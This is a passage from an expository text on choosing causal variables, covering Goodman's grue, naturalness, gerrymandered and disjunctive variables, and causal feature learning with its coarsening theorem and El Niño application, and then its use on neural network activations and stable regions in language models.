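Choosing variables for simplicity can also hide causal facts. If we describe the shed by X and Y − X, the graph has no arrows, because Y − X equals e₂. This is the simplest description available, but the fact that warm weather heats the shed is now hidden in the definition of Y − X. For the particles, the sum and difference of the positions are as independent as the positions themselves, and Spirtes notes that linear systems with normal distributions allow infinitely many such choices.

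### Grue and natural properties

Eberhardt's title refers to a puzzle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. In the definition Warren (2021) discusses, a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time *t*, or blue and not observed before *t*. Every emerald observed before *t* is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the rest are blue. Goodman introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours, to answer the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Somebody who starts with grue and bleen also has to mention a time to define "green", as grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*.

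The same reply can be made for causal variables. We can't dismiss V as a mere difference between two real quantities, since X is equally the sum of U and V. Which variables are defined in terms of others depends on the vocabulary we start with. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the green and grue hypotheses make different predictions about future emeralds, whereas the two models of the shed predict the same outcomes once we translate the actions. The models differ in which changes count as interventions on a single variable. Warren distinguishes two versions of the argument from Goodman's symmetry and argues that both fail.

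Lewis answered such puzzles by arguing that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The perfectly natural ones appear in the fundamental laws of nature, and a property is less natural the more logical steps it takes to define it from them. Because the definitions always start from the perfectly natural properties, green can be more natural than grue whatever language someone grows up with.

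Naturalness is harder to apply to the variables of medicine or psychology, which are far from fundamental physics. Total cholesterol measures the amount of one kind of molecule in the blood, while LDL cholesterol measures only the amount carried by one kind of particle. A count of definitional steps might therefore favour total cholesterol, even though it is worse for predicting a treatment's effect on heart disease. Philosophers also disagree about naturalness. Some have developed versions of Lewis's theory of laws that do without it, and Sider (2025) argues against these versions in *Accept No Substitutes*.

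### Disjunctive variables

A disjunctive variable has a value that covers several alternatives, such as "eats an apple or drinks apple juice". Hoffmann-Kolss (2023), in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, argues that Woodward's definition of an intervention stops working if arbitrary disjunctive variables are allowed.

In her example, a researcher tests whether a person's headache causes an allergic rash by giving the person a painkiller and watching for a change in the rash. The person is also allergic to apples, so the painkiller must not come with apple juice. We can define a variable Z that is 1 if the person consumes apples or does not take a painkiller, and 0 otherwise. Z counts as a cause of the rash because at least one intervention on it makes a difference. If the person has already taken the painkiller, drinking apple juice changes Z from 0 to 1 and produces a rash.

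An intervention on the headache must not be correlated with any cause of the rash that bypasses the headache. Giving the painkiller is correlated with Z by definition, so it does not qualify as an intervention. We can rule out any other treatment in the same way, by including it in the definition of Z. No intervention on the headache is then possible, so the headache can't cause the rash, whatever the facts are.

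One response is to ignore correlations that arise from definitions, but Hoffmann-Kolss objects that this leads researchers to identify a false cause instead. Woodward's test for causation requires the researcher to hold fixed the other causes of the rash. Suppose the person has a headache and has had neither apples nor a painkiller, so Z = 1. If the researcher gives the painkiller and keeps Z at 1, the person has to consume apples, and gets a rash. Curing the headache then seems to cause the rash even if the two are unrelated.

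Banning all disjunctive variables would be too strict. "Consumes apples or apple products" covers juice, pie, ice cream and dishes nobody has invented yet, but it is a sensible variable for studying an apple allergy. Hoffmann-Kolss therefore proposes that an intervention has to be independent of a disjunctive variable only if the variable's alternatives share a causal power relevant to the outcome. Apple products meet this condition because they can all give an allergic person a rash, whereas eating apples and not taking a painkiller have no relevant power in common.

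This explains why apple products belong together, but it needs a restriction on what counts as a power. Eating apples can cause a rash, and not taking a painkiller can let a headache continue. If "the power to produce a rash or let a headache continue" counts as a single power, the two alternatives share it, and the problem of excluding gerrymandered variables becomes one of excluding gerrymandered powers.

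Anyone who accepts the ban on logical overlap has another solution. Not taking a painkiller fixes Z at 1, so Z and the treatment can't be set independently and shouldn't appear in the same model. If Z is left out, the researcher doesn't have to avoid correlations with it or hold it fixed. This works only if Woodward's rule is limited to variables that could belong to the model, but he applies it to every other cause of the outcome. The ban also excludes only the combination of Z and the treatment, so by itself it gives no reason to drop Z rather than the treatment.

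### Franklin-Hall's variables problem

The values of a gerrymandered variable group states that have little in common beyond the variable's definition. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that interventionism cannot effectively exclude such variables, because it accepts anything with at least two values as a possible cause.

Her main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. When it pecks at a scarlet target, "the target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", and Woodward's principle of proportionality is supposed to explain why. A cause is proportional to its effect if changes in one correspond to changes in the other. The variable with values red and not-red meets this condition, since every change in it changes whether the pigeon pecks. But so does a variable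 with the values scarlet and cyan, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, so proportionality gives no reason to prefer the first variable.

Suppose we add that a good cause variable should cover all the ways the effect might have come about. Red now does better than scarlet. But if food, a tickle under the chin or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum would also make the pigeon peck, the best cause is "red, or food, or a tickle, or stimulation". Similarly, an ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits could no longer cite only an increase in foxes. The cause would have to be foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows.

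Stability seems to correct this. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the visual nerves are intact, while food may need moving air to carry the smell. The long disjunction depends on all these conditions together, so it is less stable than red alone. Franklin-Hall answers by building the conditions into the variable, as in "red with enough light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, and so on". The resulting variable is proportional, covers every case and depends on no background conditions. But it explains almost nothing, because by citing it we say only that the circumstances were of a kind in which the pigeon pecks.

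McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that the variable with values scarlet and cyan breaks the usual requirement that a variable's values exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, since a target could also be beige or olive green. If the target comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, the two values do cover the possibilities, and it is then true that the pigeon would not have pecked if the chip had not been scarlet.

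That deals with the scarlet and cyan variable but not with the long disjunction. Any condition and its negation exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, so "red, or food, or a tickle, or stimulation" and "none of these" do too. McDonald also assumes that the values of a variable are properties of one type, such as the colours of a particular object, and that things that can occur together belong in separate variables. These assumptions would put food and colour in separate variables, but they rely on a prior classification of properties into types, which is the kind of constraint Franklin-Hall asked for.

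She considers two sources for it. One is naturalness, but she worries that philosophers might simply copy their list of natural variables from the sciences whose success they want to explain. The other is human interests and practices. The philosopher John Campbell, for example, prefers variables we can already manipulate. We can change people's behaviour far more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which may be a reason to explain behaviour psychologically.

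### What naturalness could mean for a network

The same problem arises for a neural network's activations. Any invertible function of a layer's activation describes the layer without losing information. In layers whose axes are arbitrary, such as the one holding the word vectors, a linear redescription even corresponds to an equivalent network. Fundamental physics does little to help us choose among these descriptions, so a natural variable would have to be natural relative to the network's computation.

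Neurons are natural in this sense wherever a non-linear step acts on them separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons with values 1 and −1, and the next step replaces negative values with zero. The result is 1 and 0. If we instead describe the layer by the sum and difference of the two neurons, the values are 0 and 2. Applying the same step leaves these unchanged, so they translate back to 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The step is therefore simpler to describe in terms of the neurons than in terms of their sum and difference. This is a fact about the network rather than the researcher's vocabulary, but it doesn't make neurons good explanatory variables, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. It also doesn't help us choose variables for layers without such a step.

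Another option is to require a simple map between the neurons and the new variables. This excludes the most contrived redescriptions. Some restriction is necessary, because an alignment map that can be any invertible function may match a network to an algorithm it does not run. But requiring simplicity does not exclude the redescription of X and Y as U and V, or of the particles' positions as their sum and difference, because those maps are linear. Goodman's point also applies in a layer whose axes are arbitrary, since a direction that is simple in one set of coordinates can be complicated in another.

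Combinations aren't always artificial, either. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer adds its result to the activation it received. The network therefore explicitly computes the difference between the activations before and after a layer, even though that difference looks as contrived as V.

Reuse by later layers comes closest to Lewis's idea that natural properties are the ones that appear in the laws of nature. If *a* and *b* are two coordinates of a layer, and many later neurons respond to *a* + *b* but none to *a* − *b*, that is a reason to treat the sum as a variable. This reason still holds after a change of coordinates. If a later neuron applies weights **w** to the activation **h**, the change turns **h** into M**h** and **w**ᵀ into **w**ᵀM⁻¹, which leaves their product unchanged.

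This criterion still depends on the later neurons being a good way to divide up the later layer. If that layer's axes are arbitrary too, choosing other axes would change the list of quantities it reads. And even if we know that the network uses *a* + *b*, we still don't know how to intervene on the sum. As with total cholesterol, there are several ways to raise it by 1, and they will have different effects on any neuron that reads *a* alone.

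## Causal feature learning, a method for building causes from detailed data

Redescribing a system changes what it means to set one variable and hold the others fixed, but it doesn't change what happens when someone sets every detail of a cause at once, because no part of the cause is left to hold fixed. Causal feature learning starts from interventions that set every detail and builds macro-variables from their results. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed the method for images in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), where the micro-variables are pixels and the effect is some behaviour of a person, an animal or a neuron.

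### Grouping images by prediction and by effect

Let T be the behaviour, with values 0 and 1, such as whether a neuron fires well above its usual rate within half a second of an image appearing. Hidden circumstances H in the viewer's surroundings determine which image appears, and some may also affect T directly.

The observational partition puts images *i* and *j* in the same class if they predict the behaviour equally when merely observed:

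P(T | *i*) = P(T | *j*)

The causal partition puts them in the same class if they have the same effect when an experimenter produces them:

P(T | man(*i*)) = P(T | man(*j*))

Here man(*i*) means changing the pixels to those of image *i* without changing H. Both probabilities are averages over the hidden circumstances, but with different weights:

P(T | *i*) = Σₕ P(T | *i*, *h*) P(*h* | *i*)

P(T | man(*i*)) = Σₕ P(T | *i*, *h*) P(*h*)

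The first average weights the hidden circumstances by their probability given the image, because an image that occurs naturally is evidence about them. An experimenter's choice of image provides no such evidence, so the second average uses their overall probability.

The macro-variable C, or the visual cause of T, is the label of an image's causal class. The pixels constitute C, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause it, so C and the pixels overlap logically and shouldn't appear as separate causes in one model. C can't be ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is, because two images with different effects on T never share a class. An invertible redescription of the pixels leaves the classes unchanged.

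However, the definition doesn't require the members of a class to have anything else in common. If scarlet targets and pictures of food made Franklin-Hall's pigeon peck with the same probability, they would belong to one causal class. C may therefore be gerrymandered, and we learn something from it only when we can describe what its classes contain.

The idea of grouping states by the probabilities they imply comes from computational mechanics, a theory that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield helped to develop. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, notes that the observational partition is equivalent to a definition in Shalizi's doctoral thesis. Causal feature learning adds the causal partition, which distinguishes causes from features that, like a barometer, predict an outcome without causing it.

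### Horizontal and vertical bars

The main example in Chalupka and colleagues has two hidden causes, H₁ and H₂, each of which is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The image contains a vertical bar if H₁ is 1 and a horizontal bar if H₂ is 1. The neuron's behaviour depends on H₁ and on whether the image contains a horizontal bar. H₁ might be the presence of a nearby tree, which puts a vertical line in the image and also affects the neuron by some other route.

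| Image | H₁ when the image occurs naturally | Probability that T = 0 when observed | Probability that T = 0 when set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Vertical only | 1 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Horizontal only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

The third column has four different values, so there are four observational classes. We get the last column by averaging over H₁, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An experimenter who shows an image with a horizontal bar doesn't affect H₁, so the probability that T = 0 is (0.33 + 0)/2, or about 0.17. Without a horizontal bar, it is (1 + 0.66)/2 = 0.83. These two values give two causal classes, and C records whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

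Vertical bars still help predict T. T is 0 in 33 per cent of naturally occurring images with a vertical bar and in about 67 per cent of those without one. A classifier trained to predict T would use this difference, but adding or removing a vertical bar does not change T.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In this example, each causal class consists of whole observational classes. One partition is a coarsening of another if it merges the other's classes without splitting any. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition, so images that predict the behaviour equally almost always have the same effect on it.

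Chalupka's precise version fixes a causal partition and a confounding partition, which groups images by how probable each hidden state makes them, P(*i* | *h*). Among the probability distributions that produce these two partitions, those in which the causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational one have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper.

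The proof is easiest to follow with one hidden cause that has two states, each of which can produce both images. Let *g* be the probability of the second state, and suppose *i* and *j* have different effects. Clearing fractions turns the condition P(T | *i*) = P(T | *j*) into a quadratic equation in *g*. If this equation held for every *g*, it would hold at *g* = 0 and at *g* = 1, so the two images would give T the same probabilities in each hidden state. They would then have the same effect, contrary to our assumption. The equation therefore has at most two solutions, and any other value of *g* puts the images in different observational classes.

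Chalupka's general proof uses the same idea. With more hidden states, the condition is a polynomial equation in their probabilities, and a polynomial that is not identically zero equals zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero. Integrating over the remaining parameters extends the result to the whole set of distributions.

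An exception requires exactly tuned probabilities. Suppose H is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With image A, the probability that T = 0 is 0.2 when H is 0 and 0.8 when H is 1, and A occurs equally often in both cases. With image B, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, and B occurs four times as often when H is 1 as when H is 0. Observers find T = 0 half the time after either image, but an experimenter who chooses which image to show finds T = 0 with probability 0.5 for A and 0.35 for B. If the probability that H is 1 rises to 0.6, the observed probabilities are no longer equal, at 0.56 for A and about 0.53 for B.

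"Almost all" excludes cases like this, much as the faithfulness assumption excludes exact cancellations. But it refers to volume in a space of possible distributions, not to how often each distribution occurs in nature. Exact equality between two images' predictions also has measure zero unless something makes their underlying probabilities equal. Chalupka therefore assumes that macro-variables exist and that they, rather than coincidences, explain why many images predict the behaviour equally.

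The original theorem fixed the observational partition instead of making this assumption, an error that the philosopher Jiji Zhang pointed out. Two images give the same prediction if their probabilities satisfy one equation, but to have the same effect they must also satisfy a second, which most solutions of the first do not. For example, we could give image B many other pairs of probabilities and adjust how often it occurs so that it still gives the same prediction as A. We can therefore use the theorem to infer equal effects from equal predictions only if we already have reason to expect macro-variables.

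### From observational classes to experiments

With that assumption, the theorem saves a great many experiments. There are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, or about 10³⁰, and without the theorem an experimenter might have to test each one. With it, one image from each observational class is enough. Chalupka and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Estimate P(T | *i*) from observations and sort the images into observational classes.
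2. Choose one image from each class and show it often enough to estimate P(T | man(*i*)).
3. Give every image in the class that estimate, which merges classes with the same effect.
4. Train a neural network on the new labels, so that it can predict the causal class of an unfamiliar image.

In the bars example, the second step needs four images.

A network trained this way can still be wrong about altered images. To test one, the researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network put it in the other class, then checked whether the change affected the behaviour. At first, almost 40 per cent of the changes failed. The researchers added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels and repeated the procedure. After twenty rounds, about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned to alter horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones.

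They also tried the procedure on handwritten digits, with people judging which digit, if any, each altered image contained. In each round, five people labelled each of 10,000 images. Errors fell over successive rounds. The changes to the images grew, because turning a 9 into a 0 means altering whole strokes.

### The cause and its spurious correlate

C leaves out information that helps to predict the behaviour but doesn't affect it. To keep that information, Chalupka and colleagues define a second variable, the spurious correlate S, which assigns a number to each observational class within a causal class. In the bars example, S can be 1 for images without a vertical bar and 2 for images with one.

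C and S together identify an image's observational class, so P(T | *i*) = P(T | C, S). Chalupka and colleagues prove that no other variable that preserves these predictions has lower entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value. Any variable that preserves the predictions determines P(T | *i*), which in turn determines C and S. C and S are therefore functions of that variable, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself. In the bars example, the four classes are equally common, so C and S have a joint entropy of two bits, while recording every pixel of a ten-by-ten image could take 100 bits.

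The theorem doesn't determine what S means, because the order of the numbers within each causal class is arbitrary. If we reverse the order among images with a horizontal bar, S becomes 2 for images with exactly one bar and 1 for images with both or neither. This matters for interventions, because setting C means changing the image without changing S. With the first numbering, we set C to "horizontal bar" in a blank image by adding a horizontal bar. With the second, we have to add a vertical bar as well. Both changes have the same effect on the behaviour, but the problem of redescription returns once there are two macro-variables instead of one.

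S and C also cannot always be set independently. If one causal class contains three observational classes and another contains only one, S can be 3 only in the first. Chalupka and colleagues accept that C sometimes cannot be set to a given value without changing S, but reply that physical constraints restrict interventions on ordinary variables too.

Some spurious information can also remain in C. Suppose there are only two images, one black and one white, and a hidden factor affects both the image and the behaviour. If the images differ both in what they predict about the behaviour and in their effect on it, each partition has two classes and S is constant. Observing a white image still generally gives the behaviour a different probability than deliberately showing one.

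### Learning the cause and the effect together

In the method described so far, the investigator chooses the effect in advance. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the method to cases where the effect also consists of many detailed measurements, such as recordings from many neurons. Two inputs belong to the same causal class if every output is as probable when the experimenter sets one input as when the experimenter sets the other. Two outputs belong to the same class if they are equally probable whichever input the experimenter sets.

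The algorithm follows these definitions:

1. Estimate how probable each output is, given each input.
2. List these probabilities for each input, and cluster inputs with similar lists.
3. Do the same for each output, listing its probability given each input, and cluster the outputs.
4. Count how often each input cluster occurs with each output cluster, and merge clusters whose counts show the same pattern.

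The result estimates the causal partitions if the data come from experiments, and the observational partitions if they come from observation. In the observational case, the researcher then has to choose a representative of each input class, intervene to set the input to it, and merge the classes that have the same effect. The output classes need a similar comparison.

Chalupka and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated experiment with 10,000 images, divided equally among those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both and neither. The simulation had 100 neurons, although Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) give the number as 1,000 in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire together in a single pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm of 30 cycles a second, also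 with probability 0.8. The other neurons did not respond to the images, but half of the time they fired in their own rhythm. The researchers shuffled the neurons so that their order in the recordings did not show which half each belonged to.

The algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither), with probabilities close to the correct ones. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each kind of response in two, according to what the irrelevant neurons were doing. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the test was favourable, because they chose the images knowing which features mattered.

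### Separating causes by their determinate effects

The algorithm returns one cause with four values, although the simulation contains two separate mechanisms. To separate them, Chalupka and colleagues merge some of the effect's values into a coarser outcome, for example by recording only whether there was a pulse. They then look for a coarser cause that meets two conditions. Every way of setting the cause to a given value must give the coarser outcome the same probability, and different values must give different probabilities.

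The presence of a horizontal bar meets both conditions as a cause of the pulse, which has a probability of 0.8 with the bar and 0 without it, whether or not there is a vertical bar. The presence of a vertical bar doesn't meet both conditions, because producing an image with one is an ambiguous manipulation. The probability of a pulse is then 0.8 if the image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. A vertical bar does have a determinate effect on the rhythm. The method can therefore replace the four-valued cause with two two-valued causes whose effects combine independently. An image with both bars produces both a pulse and a rhythm with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

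However, requiring determinate effects separates only mechanisms that work independently, so it excludes some ordinary causes. If the neurons pulsed only when both bars were present, the effect of a horizontal bar would depend on the vertical one, and neither would count as a separate cause of the pulse. Ordinary causal models allow such dependence. In them, the gas grill's igniter is a cause of the flame even though it has no effect when the gas is off.

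The search also requires a lot of computation, because it tries every way of merging the values of the effect. Four values can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten values in 115,975 ways. The search would find no separate causes in almost all possible systems, so Chalupka and colleagues treat finding some as strong evidence of independent mechanisms.

### El Niño in wind and temperature maps

El Niño is a recurring warming of the equatorial Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Climate scientists define them by the surface temperature in one region, with thresholds 0.5°C above and below normal. Chalupka and colleagues tested whether causal feature learning could find them without this definition. They used 13,140 maps of east–west wind and the same number of maps of sea temperature, covering the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each map was a running weekly average on a grid of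 9 by 55 points.

Estimating full probability distributions over such maps is difficult, so they simplified the algorithm. They trained a neural network to predict the average temperature map for each wind map, and grouped the wind maps into four states by clustering these predictions. For each wind state, they measured how close each temperature map was to its neighbours among the maps that occurred with that state, since small distances indicate that the map is probable given that state. Clustering these distances gave four temperature states.

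One temperature state matched El Niño and another La Niña. About 75 per cent of the maps in the first state were above the El Niño threshold, and about 85 per cent of those in the second were below the La Niña threshold. The El Niño state occurred only when winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and then only about a quarter of the time. K-means, a standard clustering method, did worse when applied to the temperature maps alone, even with up to 16 clusters. Causal feature learning did not find El Niño or La Niña in randomly reshuffled data, which suggests that the original result came from the relation between wind and temperature.

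The effective sample is smaller than 13,140 maps because maps for consecutive days are averages over mostly the same days. El Niño also returns only every three to seven years, so the 36 years of data contain about five to twelve episodes.

In the reshuffled data, all four wind states implied the same temperatures, so they correctly counted as one state. But the four temperature states remained separate, because the definition distinguishes outputs that differ in probability, and theirs were about 8, 40, 25 and 27 per cent. Finding several effect states is therefore not evidence that anything caused them.

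The study provides only candidate causes, because sea temperature also affects wind and the coarsening theorem assumes no feedback. Chalupka and colleagues suggest testing the candidates in climate models, where a researcher can change the wind state and see whether El Niño becomes more likely. They also say the theorem guarantees that each wind state has an unambiguous effect. This claim is too strong, because the algorithm compares average temperatures rather than whole distributions, and asking it for four clusters can group winds that have different effects.

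### Job training and newspapers

In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) apply the method to people. To handle continuous outcomes such as income, they divide the outcome into intervals and compare the probability of each interval instead of each exact value. The coarsening theorem then still applies. The result depends on where the boundaries are. With a single boundary at $10,000, for example, a programme that raised everybody's income from $2,000 to $9,000 would appear to have no effect.

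Their first dataset comes from an American job training programme that assigned places at random. They clustered combinations of age, education and training status by the predicted change in income. Trained and untrained participants under 20 mostly fell into the same cluster, while training made more difference to which cluster older participants fell into. A conventional regression also showed that people above the average age gained significantly more from the training. This finding is useful for identifying who benefits, but it doesn't establish the clusters as causes, because the programme randomised only training, not age or education.

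The second dataset covers 3,347 people who received a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, to the more conservative *Washington Times*, or to neither. In the original analysis, both newspapers appeared to make readers' political views slightly more liberal, but the effects were not statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' background characteristics with cluster labels, the *Times* appeared to make its readers more conservative instead. This result is more intuitive, but it is weak evidence that the clusters are better variables, because the estimate that changed sign was never significant.

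### Tolerance and systems without a coarse description

In both applications, the researchers chose the number of clusters. Chalupka suggests starting with more clusters than needed and merging those with similar probabilities. He tried this on simulated data about the effect of colour on the skin's electrical conductance, starting with six classes of colour and six of response. Merging produced the correct four observational classes of colour, but three classes of response instead of two. The extra class was small and lay at the boundary. The researcher still has to choose how similar the probabilities must be for clusters to be merged.

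Some tolerance is unavoidable, because estimated probabilities are never exactly equal and true ones rarely are. Dong's condition that an effect be "sufficiently determinate" suggests amending the method so that the effects of a class's members under intervention can differ by up to a stated amount, rather than having to be the same.

With this amendment, we lose the unique partition that exact equality guarantees. Suppose three images produce a behaviour with probabilities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.48, and we tolerate differences of up to 0.05. The second image can share a class with either the first or the third, but all three can't share one because the first and third differ by 0.08. Another version of the method, designed for agents with utilities, uses the agent's aims to determine which differences matter.

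Huang and colleagues approach approximation differently. They use a theorem about graphs to argue that there are partitions in which any sufficiently large parts of two classes are related, on average, in nearly the same way as the whole classes. This property is weaker than a determinate effect because an average can hide a few states that behave very differently, and an intervention might produce one of them.

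Tolerance can't guarantee a useful summary. If every image has a clearly different effect, each forms its own causal class, and C is no simpler than the pixels. Chalupka and colleagues point out that non-trivial macro-variables, strictly defined, are a measure-zero case. Many familiar macro-variables, such as temperature, also vary continuously, while the method assumes a manageable number of discrete values. Whether a given system, including a neural network, has a coarse causal description is therefore an empirical question. Researchers have applied the method to the hidden layers of neural networks.

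## Grouping a network's activations by their downstream effects

Causal feature learning can be applied to a hidden layer by treating the layer's activation as the image and the network's output as the behaviour. Two activations belong to the same causal class if the rest of the network computes the same output from both. The later layers perform fixed arithmetic, so a researcher can compare two activations exactly by running those layers on each, instead of estimating probabilities from repeated trials.

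### Observing and setting an activation

With images, observation can mislead because hidden circumstances affect both the image and the viewer. This confounding does not arise for a hidden layer if the activation includes everything that feeds the output. In a transformer, this means the activations at all token positions after a given layer. The output is then a function of that state, whether a text produced the state or a researcher wrote it in. The observational and causal partitions therefore agree on every state that a text can produce, but the causal partition also covers states that no text produces.

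The two partitions can differ when the variable is only part of the state. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the output is y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). In a collection of texts, both neurons are 0 on half the texts and 1 on the other half. The second neuron plays the role of the hidden circumstance. Whenever we observe h₁ = 1, h₂ is also 1, so y is 1. If we set h₁ to 1 instead, h₂ is still 0 in half the runs, so y is 1 only half the time.

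The same thing happens with a subspace, where the remaining directions play this role, and with a single token position, where the rest of the text plays it. For example, the activation at a full stop might indicate that a text is in French and so predict a French continuation. Copying that activation into an English text might barely change the continuation, because later layers also use the activations at other positions.

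### Partitions of a two-neuron layer

If we take both neurons together, the classes are easy to draw.

| Activation (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Every activation with h₁ + h₂ at most 1 gives y = 0, so these form one class. For c > 1, each line h₁ + h₂ = c is its own class, with y = c − 1. The macro-variable is therefore the sum of the neurons, although nobody proposed it beforehand, and setting the sum determines y. If we only ask whether y is above 0, there are two classes, divided by the line h₁ + h₂ = 1.

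A class can consist of separate regions. Suppose an output fires when h₁ is above 1 or below −1. The activations that make it fire form one class with two regions. No single threshold on a direction can pick out this class, and averaging its members can be misleading, since the average of h₁ = 2 and h₁ = −2 is 0, which doesn't make the output fire. As with images, we can't tell from the partition whether such a class is gerrymandered.

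### The grain problem

If the first network had a second output equal to h₁, the two outputs together would determine both neurons above the line h₁ + h₂ = 1, so every activation there would be alone in its class. A language model has far more outputs, one probability for each token in its vocabulary. Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, computes 151,936 probabilities from an activation of 896 numbers. Two different activations will almost always differ in at least one probability, if only in the tenth decimal place. If the outcome is the full output distribution, the causal partition therefore puts almost every activation in its own class.

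One remedy is to choose a coarser outcome. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the space of representations into one region per token and uses each region's volume to measure how broad the token's meaning is. This partition is manageable, but it leaves out effects beyond the next token. Two activations that both favour "the" would share a class even if one led to a recipe and the other to a legal contract.

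The other remedy is to set a tolerance, so that states with nearly equal effects can share a class. *CaFe DBSCAN* (Weber, Miklautz and colleagues, 2023) groups states with a density-based algorithm. Such algorithms connect close neighbours, so a chain of small differences can put two states with very different effects in the same class.

Both remedies merge activations that have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the rule against this the abstract invariance condition. In their example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one plan and 0.1 under another. An analyst merges the two plans as "cheap", which makes the effect of a cheap plan ambiguous because it depends on which one is chosen, as with total cholesterol. They resolve this by treating "set the plan to cheap" as a random choice between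 the two plans, with the randomness representing the information lost in the merge.

This makes the coarse model consistent, but it changes the apparent causal structure. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan. The first company sells plan 1 to 40 per cent of its customers and plan 2 to 10 per cent, and the second company does the reverse. A claim on a cheap plan therefore succeeds with probability (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. In the coarse model, the company seems to affect claims even when the type of plan is fixed.

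In the two-neuron network, setting the layer to the class "y above 0" could mean setting y to 0.1 or to 10. The average effect of setting the layer to this class depends on which activations in the class are common, which depends on the collection of texts. Two researchers using different texts could therefore report different effects for the same class in the same network.

### Stable regions in language models

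A tolerance would be less arbitrary if the later layers smoothed out small differences. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found evidence of this smoothing in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They recorded the activations A and B that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer. They reran the first prompt, replacing A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

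For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper as training progressed. Before training, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Several other families of models gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

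Stable regions appear to be much larger than the regions in which a network computes linearly. A path between dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched sign along it.

However, each boundary is found in a particular context and might lie elsewhere in another. If two prompts differ only in their last token, the earlier positions have the same activations in both, so setting α to 1 reproduces the run on the second prompt. If the prompts are unrelated, setting α to 1 combines activations from the end of one text with those from the rest of another, a state that perhaps no text would produce.

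In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat stretches flatter and the jump sharper. The flat stretches mostly remained when they froze the output of the attention blocks, which move information between token positions, but disappeared when they froze the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Some pairs of prompts showed no flat stretches.

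No single tolerance seems to suit a whole activation space. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards various directions in six language models and recorded the angle at which the effect on a late layer passed a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure, so some never reached the threshold and others passed it almost immediately. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions. This works for comparing two directions, but regions drawn with different thresholds do not form a single partition of the space.

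Their main question was whether some directions are special. For a concept such as gender, they subtracted the average activation for sentences like "She ran home" from the average for sentences like "He ran home". They then combined two such directions and fitted the changes that just reached the threshold to

(x₁/r₁)ᵖ + (x₂/r₂)ᵖ = 1

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions, and r₁ and r₂ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If *p* is 2, the boundary is an ellipse and neither direction is special. If *p* is larger, mixtures have to be larger than they otherwise would be to reach the threshold. The researchers found that *p* was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive directions, 2.3 means that an even mixture must be about 5 per cent larger than a change along one of them. This is a small difference,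 but random directions don't show it, so it is some evidence that the concept directions reflect the network's own computation.

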